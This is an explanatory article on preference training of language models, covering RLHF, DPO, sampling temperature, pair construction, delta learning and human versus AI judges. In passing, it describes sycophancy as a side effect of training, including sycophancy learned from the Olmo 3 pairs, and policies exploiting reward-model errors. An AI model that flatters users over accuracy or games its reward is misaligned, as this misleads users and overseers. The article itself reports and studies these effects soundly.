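# Training language models on human or AI preferences, and its side effects

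## What preference training is

Preference training is a stage in developing a language model in which people, or another AI model, compare two or more responses to the same prompt and record which is better. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. This is one of the main ways to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. It also changes the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, because a label records only which response was preferred, and training can act on any difference between the responses, including those the judge didn't care about.

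### From tokens to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in that vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can take any value and means little on its own. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

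p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing, since only the differences between them count. To write a response, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. (Developers can make the draw more or less random with the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax.)

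The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in their survey of the field for statisticians. For a prompt x and a response y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

π(y | x) = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Any particular long response is therefore very improbable. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Training methods handle this by using ratios, such as how many times more probable a response has become, and logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

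A language model can be treated as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Changing the model's behaviour means moving probability from some responses to others, since the probabilities must add up to one.

### Why ask which is better

Preference training comes after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This teaches it language and a good deal of knowledge, but not to answer questions consistently. In SFT, the developer collects prompts with good responses, written by people or by a stronger model, and trains the model to make those exact responses more probable. This kind of imitation works well for teaching the basic form of an answer.

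Liu and colleagues point out that training on demonstrations has limits. Good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set does not adapt when requirements change, and there is rarely a single correct response for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Choosing between two candidates is usually much less work than writing an ideal response. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats this as a core reason preference data works so well, and thinks it holds for AI judges as well as for people.

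One could instead ask the judge for a score, say from 1 to 5, but scores are only comparable if raters use the scale in the same way. One rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the same rater may grow harsher over an afternoon, whereas someone who sees two responses side by side applies the same standards to both. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on rankings and to keep ratings, if at all, as extra information. Developers even discard the strength of a preference. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other, and the researchers reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it.

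A preference label is cheap to collect and fairly robust, but it carries little information. It doesn't record how much better the preferred response was, or why. It also doesn't show that the preferred response was good, since both responses may be wrong and one will still be labeled "chosen".

### One prompt through the loop

Liu and colleagues use a running example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. In it, someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Preference training would handle that prompt in five steps.

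1. Sample. The developer obtains at least two different responses. In the PRISM example they come from two different models: Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma" and nothing more, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. Developers often prefer to draw both responses from the model they are training, in which case the data is on-policy.

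2. Judge. A human rater preferred the second answer. The developer stores the prompt together with the chosen and the rejected response, and this record is a preference pair. Nothing in it shows whether the rater liked the correct name, the greater length, the caveat or the helpful advice.

3. Fit. From many thousands of such pairs, the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has swapped for one that returns a single number, and the training pushes that number higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones. The reward model can then score responses that no judge has ever seen.

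4. Train. The developer adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A frozen copy of the model from before this step, the reference model, serves as an anchor, and the policy pays a penalty for straying from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges this step with the previous one and adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

5. Check. The developer compares the new model with the old one. Does it now name the right president? Then come the questions that nobody put to the raters. Have its answers grown longer everywhere? Does it hedge about things it knows perfectly well? If a user insists that the president is Zuma, does it give in? (Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy is sycophancy.)

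The loop often repeats, with new responses from the updated model. Lambert notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

Preference training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the judging, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI model does it, using written instructions or a list of principles that some developers call a constitution. The rest of the training loop can stay the same. Many writers also call DPO a form of RLHF, although it involves no reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Much of the appeal of AI judges is their lower cost. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, and observes that many newcomers skip human data altogether.

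### Measuring how far the model has moved

The penalty in the fourth step needs a measure of distance between the trained policy π and the reference model π_ref. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The KL divergence is computed by drawing responses from the trained model, dividing each response's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the trained model gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

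Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder toward high reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the policy may find responses that exploit the reward model's errors instead of responses that people would like.

Two features of the formula matter for side effects. First, it measures how much the policy has changed but not which behaviours changed, so the same divergence can come from answering questions about presidents correctly or from adding caveats. Second, the developer computes it on the training prompts, so it doesn't directly restrain behaviour on other prompts.

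### History

Preference training was used on agents that act in an environment, such as a video game, before it was used on language models. The environment ordinarily supplies the reward for such agents. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues instead asked a person to compare short segments of the agent's behaviour, fitted a reward predictor to the choices, and trained the agent on the predicted reward. To limit the number of comparisons, they asked about the segments on which several copies of the predictor disagreed most. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that the feedback required can be as little as 1% of the agent's actions. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019),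 training them to continue and summarise passages.

In 2022, researchers applied the method to general assistants. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in the sequence that became standard: supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did similar work in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where raters conversed with the model and picked one of two replies. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used an AI model instead of human raters to compare replies for harmlessness. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which made preference training simple enough for groups with no reinforcement learning infrastructure.

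### Where the stage stands in 2026

Preference training now shares the last part of the training pipeline with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model saw in training, describes RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based verifier. The verifier might compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on a program. Where such a check exists, there seems little reason to prefer a judge's opinion, but much of what people ask of an assistant can't be checked this way.

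The clearest public view of how the stages fit together comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and the intermediate models for its Olmo 3 family. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.25 million SFT examples, then on 200,000 preference pairs with DPO, then on about 105,000 prompts with reinforcement learning. They later extended the last stage and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Some of the scores after each stage:

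| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL (3.0) | Longer RL (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, with an AI judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the chat score more than any other stage and also improved mathematics, but it made instruction following worse. The IFEval score fell by 3.3 points, which is probably not noise, since repeated runs have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points and the 7-billion-parameter model also lost 2 points at this stage. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that fall, but it also lowered the chat score. After the longer run, the chat score was exactly what it had been after SFT, so a model's final scores may not show how much it changed between stages.

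Ettinger and colleagues built the preference pairs for this model by taking every chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without having a judge compare them. They assumed that the large model would generally reason better. The contrast between the responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen ones. Fine-tuning a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses alone lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while running DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning, the preference data was more varied. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, count 125,000 large-versus-small pairs, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected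 responses, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations.

The boundary between preference training and training on verifiable rewards is also blurry. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but the second stage also used AI feedback. About a fifth of its prompts were general chat, and an AI judge scored each response to them between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues left out the KL penalty, so this stage, unlike DPO, did not anchor the model to its starting point. They call leaving it out common practice and report that it caused neither instability nor over-optimization.

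The companies behind the strongest models disclose far less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material for that older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in the company's constitution without naming a method, and separately mentions that crowd workers help to improve the company's models through "preference selection". The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention preference data, which is weak evidence that OpenAI used none. None of these training descriptions gives the number of pairs or the source of the responses. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has yet been released with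 both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Anyone assessing such a model from outside has to use its behaviour to infer what the preference stage did.

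## Sampling the responses to be compared

Preference training starts with two or more responses to the same prompt, and a label can only teach something if those responses differ. The DPO update makes this easy to see. According to Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, one pair changes the model's parameters in the direction

β · w · [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

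Each ∇ term is the parameter change that raises the probability of its response fastest. The weight w is larger when the model currently ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. If the two responses are identical, the terms cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair, regardless of the judge's label. A reward model also learns nothing from such a pair, because it learns from the difference between the two responses' scores.

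The rater also has to be able to notice the difference. Suppose one answer gives a legal deadline as 28 days and the other as 21, and the rater doesn't know the law. The rater still has to pick one and will probably go by tone or layout, so training will act on those. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT responses with very similar content to show how noisy such choices can be.

Developers get variety in two ways. They can sample one model several times with some randomness, or they can use several models.

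### Temperature

Temperature, written T, controls the randomness by dividing every logit before the softmax:

p_T(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the likely tokens more, and a higher one makes unlikely tokens more probable. At T = 0, which software handles as a special case, the model always takes the most likely token.

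Take a question with three possible answers, each one token long, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, and dividing by their sum gives 0.992, 0.008 and 0.0005. Two independent draws agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squared probabilities, and otherwise they differ:

| T | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Two draws differ |
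|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 18% |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 47% |

With 10,000 prompts like this one and two draws for each, a developer would get about 165 usable pairs at T = 0.5 and about 1,830 at T = 1. Higher temperatures also make unlikely answers more common. At T = 2, answer C, which may well be nonsense, comes up one time in ten, compared with one in fifty at T = 1.

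### Different wording and different substance

Real responses are longer than one token, and the software applies the temperature at every token, so small chances of divergence add up. Suppose that at each of 200 positions the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01. At T = 1, two responses will be identical only about 2% of the time. At T = 0.5, the likelier token's probability rises to 0.9999, and the two responses will be identical 96% of the time. A real model's probabilities vary from position to position, but the example shows how a moderate change in temperature can make responses that almost always differ almost always identical.

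At ordinary temperatures, long responses nearly always differ in wording, but it matters much more whether they differ in substance. "Cyril Ramaphosa is the president" and "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa" are different responses, but a model can learn only phrasing from a preference between them. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) separates a response's intent (what it will convey) from its phrasing. It argues that a higher temperature adds variety to both but mostly to the phrasing, and that the text often loses coherence before its content varies much.

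Their remedy is to sample in two stages. The model first writes a short intent, such as a few keywords or a one-line summary, at a high temperature. It then writes the response at a lower temperature, with the intent in view. The reasoning rests on an identity for entropy, H, which measures how unpredictable a sample is. For an intent i and a response r:

H(r) = H(i) + H(r | i) − H(i | r)

Sampling the intent at a higher temperature raises the first term. Sampling the response at a higher temperature raises the second, but it also raises the third, which is the part of the intent that can't be recovered from the response. In the extreme, the response is so random that it no longer depends on the intent.

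Ahmed and colleagues tried this with a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 182 competitive programming problems. With ten attempts per problem, the model solved 55, compared with 48 under ordinary sampling. With one attempt, it solved 30, compared with 34 under ordinary sampling. This trade-off may suit building preference pairs, where a failed attempt can serve as the rejected response, though they did not test this. The intent has to contain enough information. On mathematics problems, first-attempt accuracy was 70.5% with a dense summary of each coming step, 35.3% with a one-word intent, and 60.0% with ordinary sampling.

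They also combined the method with DPO by adding intents to an existing preference dataset and training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. At any given level of variety, the resulting model earned a higher reward than one trained with plain DPO. An automated classifier rated its responses better on five of 14 measures, mostly of coherence and content quality, but worse on five others, which concerned toxicity. More variety brings out more of the responses a model can produce, including undesirable ones.

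### Too cold and too hot

The lower limit on temperature appears in practice much as the arithmetic predicts. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) ran three rounds of DPO on two small models, with fresh samples in each round. Below a certain temperature, which differed between the two models, repeated samples were largely identical and could not supply pairs.

At the upper limit, one response becomes garbled. A judge will then prefer the readable one regardless of its content, so the model can learn from the label only that fluent text is better than broken text, which it has already learned. Because judges agree on the pair, it looks like a valid, high-confidence training example, and a developer who checks only for agreement between judges won't spot the problem.

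The highest usable temperature depends on whether the software also drops unlikely tokens before drawing, as many systems do. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p, top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and min-p keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) sampled from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after DPO and raised the temperature until responses were nearly always incoherent strings of tokens. Sampling was usable up to about T = 1.5 without truncation, 1.7 with top-p of 0.9, 2.5 with top-k of 180, and 4 with min-p of 0.1. A published temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the truncation setting.

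Within these limits, more randomness does not necessarily make responses worse. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model continued Shakespeare's sonnets, with top-p at 0.9 and 20 random seeds per temperature. The score measured how closely the text matched the reference in short runs of characters. The average score was lowest at a temperature of 0.5 and highest at around 1.5, and the results became less stable at 2.0.

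Two experiments suggest that preference pairs work best when the responses are sampled at a moderate temperature. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, lowering the temperature to about 0.9 helped a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model because the rejected responses became closer to the chosen ones and harder to tell apart. Below that, the two became indistinguishable and training suffered. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that temperature barely changed the average reward of the responses but did change the gap between the chosen and the rejected one. When the temperature was too low, the gap was small and the model learned too little from the data. When it was too high, the samples contained tokens that the current policy would rarely produce, so training corrected text the model was unlikely to write anyway. *InCo-DPO* used a default temperature of 0.6, which suggests that the 0.9 threshold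 is specific to the first paper's model and setup.

### Temperature when a program does the scoring

The most detailed temperature experiments come from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checks the final answer and no one states a preference. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model twice with 16 responses per problem, sampling at temperature 0.6 in one run and 1.0 in the other. They tested both versions at 0.6, and the one trained at 0.6 learned more slowly. In their low-temperature experiments, the entropy of the model's token choices was either extremely low from the start or fell to near zero within about 100 steps, and learning eventually stalled. They hypothesize that similar responses concentrate the update on a few recurring tokens.

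It is difficult to pick the best temperature in advance, because one that looks good early in training may fail later. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, therefore used several temperatures for the same prompt. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight responses per problem. With a single temperature, training converged satisfactorily only below 1.4. Combining T = 1.0 with four values between 1.8 and 2.1 did as well as the best single setting. Raising the higher values to between 2.8 and 3.1 still gave an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.56 at best. A few sensible responses per prompt seem to be enough for training to succeed.

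Zhuang and colleagues also changed the temperature within a response, raising it where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain and lowering it where the prediction was more certain. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 0.267, compared with 0.231 at a fixed temperature of 1.0 and 0.246 at 1.2. But on one of the benchmarks, the 2025 AIME competition, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 0.517 to 0.405.

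These results apply only partly to preference training. A checker gives no signal when all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, so a bad temperature shows up as wasted samples. A judge can always be made to choose, even between two correct answers or two wrong ones, so a bad temperature produces just as many preference labels, but fewer of them are informative.

### Published settings

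The best temperature also changes as the model does. Meta's researchers noticed this in *Llama 2* (2023), when they sampled many responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. After RLHF, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, and they concluded that developers have to readjust it as training goes on. The three-answer example shows why. Suppose training has sharpened the probabilities from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.992, 0.008 and 0.0005. Two draws at T = 1 will now differ only 1.7% of the time, and the developer has to sample at T = 2 to get the old distribution back. (This loss of variety is a side effect in its own right.)

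Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, sampled at a low temperature of 0.2. They could use a temperature this low because they took the two responses from different models and didn't need randomness to make them differ.

| Source | How the responses were used | Temperature | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, after RLHF | Keep the one with the highest reward | 1.2–1.3 | 10–100 |
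| Muldrew and colleagues | Pair from the model in training, GPT-4 as judge | 0.7 | 2 |
| *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* | Best response against all the others | 1.0 | Several |
| Curci and colleagues | One response from each of two models | 0.2, top-p 0.9 | 2 |
| He and colleagues | Group scored by checking answers | 1.0 | 16 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Group scored by checking answers | 1.0–1.4, mixed | 8 |

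None of these is a safe default for another model. A simple precaution is to sample pairs of responses to a few hundred prompts at several temperatures, then read them to see whether the two responses differ enough in substance for a judge to choose between them.

### How many candidates, and which two

Sampling more responses is an alternative to raising the temperature. In the three-answer example at T = 1, two draws give at least two different answers 18% of the time, four draws 34%, eight draws 57% and sixteen draws 81%. All of these responses come from the model's ordinary distribution, so this method uses more computing time but avoids the garbled text that a higher temperature can produce. Judging also takes more work, since eight responses make 28 possible pairs. This is one reason pipelines with many candidates usually have a model score each response once and build the pairs from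 the scores.

The developer then has to choose two responses to compare. Pairing the best with the worst gives the most reliable label, since even a careless judge will usually get it right. But a very bad response may lose for a reason unrelated to what the developer wants to teach. A label on two close responses is more informative when it is right, but it is wrong more often. Lambert describes a compromise from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI judgments, that pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* instead compares the top response with all the rest.

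While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found by trial and error that a wide gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses helps. They first tried to update an older pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and using newer models to write the responses. The new data gave no gains and did worse than the dataset they had used for OLMo 2. They suspect that most of the newer models were so capable that chosen and rejected responses were about equally good. They fixed this by including responses from weaker models in every set and always taking the worst response as the rejected one.

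This can be reconciled with the finding that harder, closer pairs are better, because the two experiments started with very different amounts of contrast. Ettinger and colleagues improved results by adding contrast to pairs that had too little, whereas the pairs in the Gemma experiment had plenty, and reducing it helped until the responses became too similar.

A developer with a limited budget for labels can also choose which pairs to send to the judge. At each step, Muldrew and colleagues sampled two responses to each of 2,048 or 4,000 prompts and had GPT-4 label only 128 of the pairs. They chose the pairs where the model's implied preference was strongest, measured by how far DPO had moved the probability of one response relative to the other. Many of these were pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, which change the model most. On film reviews, after 256 labels, the trained model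 beat the original in 82% of comparisons, compared with 76% when pairs were chosen at random. On summaries of Reddit posts, after 512 labels, it beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, compared with 56% for random pairs. The model trained on each task had fewer than a billion parameters.

Another approach is to deliberately make the two responses differ in a known way. Lambert's example is a prompt asking for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer samples one response with the letter condition in the prompt and one without, then labels the first as the chosen response to the full prompt. The developer therefore knows what difference the label is meant to reflect, which isn't true of most preference data. The responses still differ in other ways, though, and Lambert remarks that the unconstrained poem was also a worse poem.

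### The model's own responses or someone else's

Samples from the model being trained show its habits, including the ones that need correcting. In reinforcement learning, data is strictly on-policy only if it comes from the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the same family of models. Lambert considers such data particularly important for effective RLHF because every model has its own patterns of writing, but adds that the need for it is not well documented.

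*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of one step of DPO in a simplified setting. The step raises the probability of a response that wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it for one that wins less often. If a response never appears in the data, its probability does not change. So if a model has a bad habit and the pairs come from another model without it, training gives no direct signal against the habit. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should put better responses into the data and train in rounds, sampling new responses from the updated model each time.

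In a real network the separation is less clean, because the same parameters produce every response. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable. This spillover lets a model learn from borrowed responses, and it also means that preference training can change behaviour that appears in no pair.

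If the model being trained never produces a good answer, pairs sampled only from that model won't contain one. *InCo-DPO* describes a hybrid in which a stronger model writes the first few tokens, four by default, and the model in training continues from there. The average reward rose with the length of the opening up to about 50 tokens, then declined.

### Delta learning and the Olmo 3 pairs

Responses borrowed from other models can also be paired without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a preference pair is useful mainly because its two responses differ in quality, and that neither has to be very good. The paper took prompts from Tülu 3, an earlier open training recipe, and built 264,806 pairs. Every chosen response came from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and every rejected one from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling.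 Training on these pairs worked about as well as training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which had relied on far stronger models. The chosen responses did not need to come from a model stronger than the one in training. If the larger model is better on average, the trained model can learn from the difference between the two models' responses and become better than both.

Ettinger and colleagues used this approach for both versions of Olmo 3. The reasoning version learned only from the pairs of Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B responses described earlier. One reason was that few open models write out their reasoning, so there was no large pool of them to sample and judge. The researchers filtered only the chosen responses, because they thought a mistake in a rejected response might provide a useful contrast.

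For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues used equal numbers of pairs from the same two models, now with reasoning switched off, and pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The judged responses came from a pool of 23 models, with the two changes that guaranteed a weak response in each set. In the smaller set of multi-turn pairs, the two conversations differed only in the last turn, so that the label could not refer to anything earlier. They found that the two main sources complemented each other.

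The difficulty is that a large and a small model differ in more than quality. Curci and colleagues put a number on this. Take any surface feature, such as a bulleted list, that appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's responses and a share p_r of the rejected model's. Someone who looked at that feature alone, and guessed when it gave no help, could identify the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

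Suppose the large model's response is always labeled as better, and the large model uses lists 80% of the time and the small one 30%. Picking the response with a list, and guessing when both or neither have one, then matches the label in 75% of pairs. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. Sampling from a pool of models and having a judge label the pairs reduces the problem, since a model that often uses lists will win some comparisons and lose others. Some of the problem remains if better models use more lists.

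Their experiments show how large these differences can be. When responses from Qwen3 4B were paired with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset of responses from several models compared by an AI judge. Two OLMo 2 models wrote responses of about equal length, but training on their pairs also gave poor results. In one set of responses to mathematics problems, formatting marks alone perfectly separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

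Curci and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on both kinds of data. The judged dataset raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. During training, models fitted the single-pair labels much more easily than the judged ones but didn't get better at the tasks, as one would expect if they were learning to recognise a writing style. Taking responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models they tested. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, still well below the gain from the judged data.

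This is hard to reconcile fully with Olmo 3, where DPO on pairs from a single large and a single small model clearly helped. Curci and colleagues tested the same two Qwen models, among others, but they used different prompts and trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. Their sampling temperature of 0.2, the only value they tried, may also have contributed. At that temperature a model uses its most likely format almost every time, which pushes p_c and p_r toward 0 or 1 and can widen the gap between them. The safest reading is that delta learning can work, but that nothing in the pairs determines which of their many consistent differences the trained model should copy. Blank and colleagues found that the model learned sycophancy, among other things, from the Olmo 3 pairs.

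Developers can check for the most visible of these differences before training. If a simple classifier given only length and formatting can predict which response won, the policy can learn the same rule. The classifier will miss differences in attitude or willingness to agree, so developers have to test the trained model for those.

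## Getting judgments from people and from AI models

The judge that compares the sampled responses is usually either a paid rater who follows written guidelines or an AI model given similar instructions in its prompt. Both return the same kind of label, but they make somewhat different mistakes.

### What human raters see and do

Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for training models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered judgments on 40,476 pairs for one of these datasets, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and published their instructions to raters.

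The rater reads a conversation and two candidate replies to its last turn, each from a different model. The rater scores each reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then compares the two on a six-step scale that runs from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better", and explains the choice in a sentence or two. Raters may search the web but may not use AI tools.

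The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. In one example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, so a reply that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong should beat one that names England and gets both details right. If a question rests on a false premise, raters should generally prefer the reply that points this out. Raters skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and for unsafe content, so the dataset has no direct evidence about how to answer those.

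The scale has no midpoint. Raters who consider two replies tied should mark the shorter one as slightly better, so some of the "slightly better" labels reflect only a rule about length. Other projects allow ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. People use such an option very unevenly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns aesthetic judgments, individual raters declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The paper also supports the common preference for comparisons over scores. When raters gave scores instead, one averaged 2.30 and another 3.65.

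A rater can also compare more than two responses at once. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had people rank several responses, without ties. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and the rater has to read the prompt only once.

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference through two companies. Scale AI handled most of the data, and Translated handled the languages other than English. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. The labels from Scale AI were mostly firm preferences, while those from Translated clustered around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the replies closer in quality. A label of "much better" may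 not mean the same thing from different suppliers.

### How often raters agree

People comparing the same two responses often disagree. Lee and colleagues quote an estimated agreement of 73–77% for OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three raters choosing between responses in emotional conversations agreed 57.6% of the time on average.

Since two people who toss coins agree half the time, researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

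κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of raters in AttuneBench scored 0.23, 0.21 and −0.02. The pair with the lowest score also differed most in age, sex and history of anxiety, but with only three raters this could easily be a coincidence.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated comparisons after three days and picked the same side in 68% of 75 cases. When their first judgment had been "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 cases (59%), not much better than chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

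HelpSteer3-Preference reports a far higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. However, Wang and colleagues computed this after cleaning the data. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three were still more than two points apart. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the labels they kept and is a poor guide to how often raters agreed before the cleaning.

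Some pairs are harder to judge than others. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people judged 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them. Agreement among the people ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the pair.

### How an AI model gives a label

Lee and colleagues describe a typical prompt for an AI judge. It starts with instructions, which may define what a good response is. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then presents the text and the two responses, and ends with an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=".

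The developer can read the choice from the judge's text or from its token probabilities. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used the text, with a prompt that told GPT-4.1 nano to reply with only "A" or "B" and included the line "Pick one, even if neither is good!" Lee and colleagues used the probabilities. If the judge gives the token "1" a probability of 0.54 and the token "2" a probability of 0.36, rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.6 and 0.4. These values preserve some of the judge's uncertainty, which would be lost if the developer recorded only the answer "1".

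The judge can also explain its reasoning before it chooses. On summaries, this raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. Other plausible improvements lowered agreement. Giving the judge eight worked examples along with the detailed instructions reduced it to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 explanations sampled at a temperature of 1 reduced it to 72.8%. Lee and colleagues point out that people agree with each other about 78% of the time, but this comparison slightly favors the judge because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human rater had been confident.

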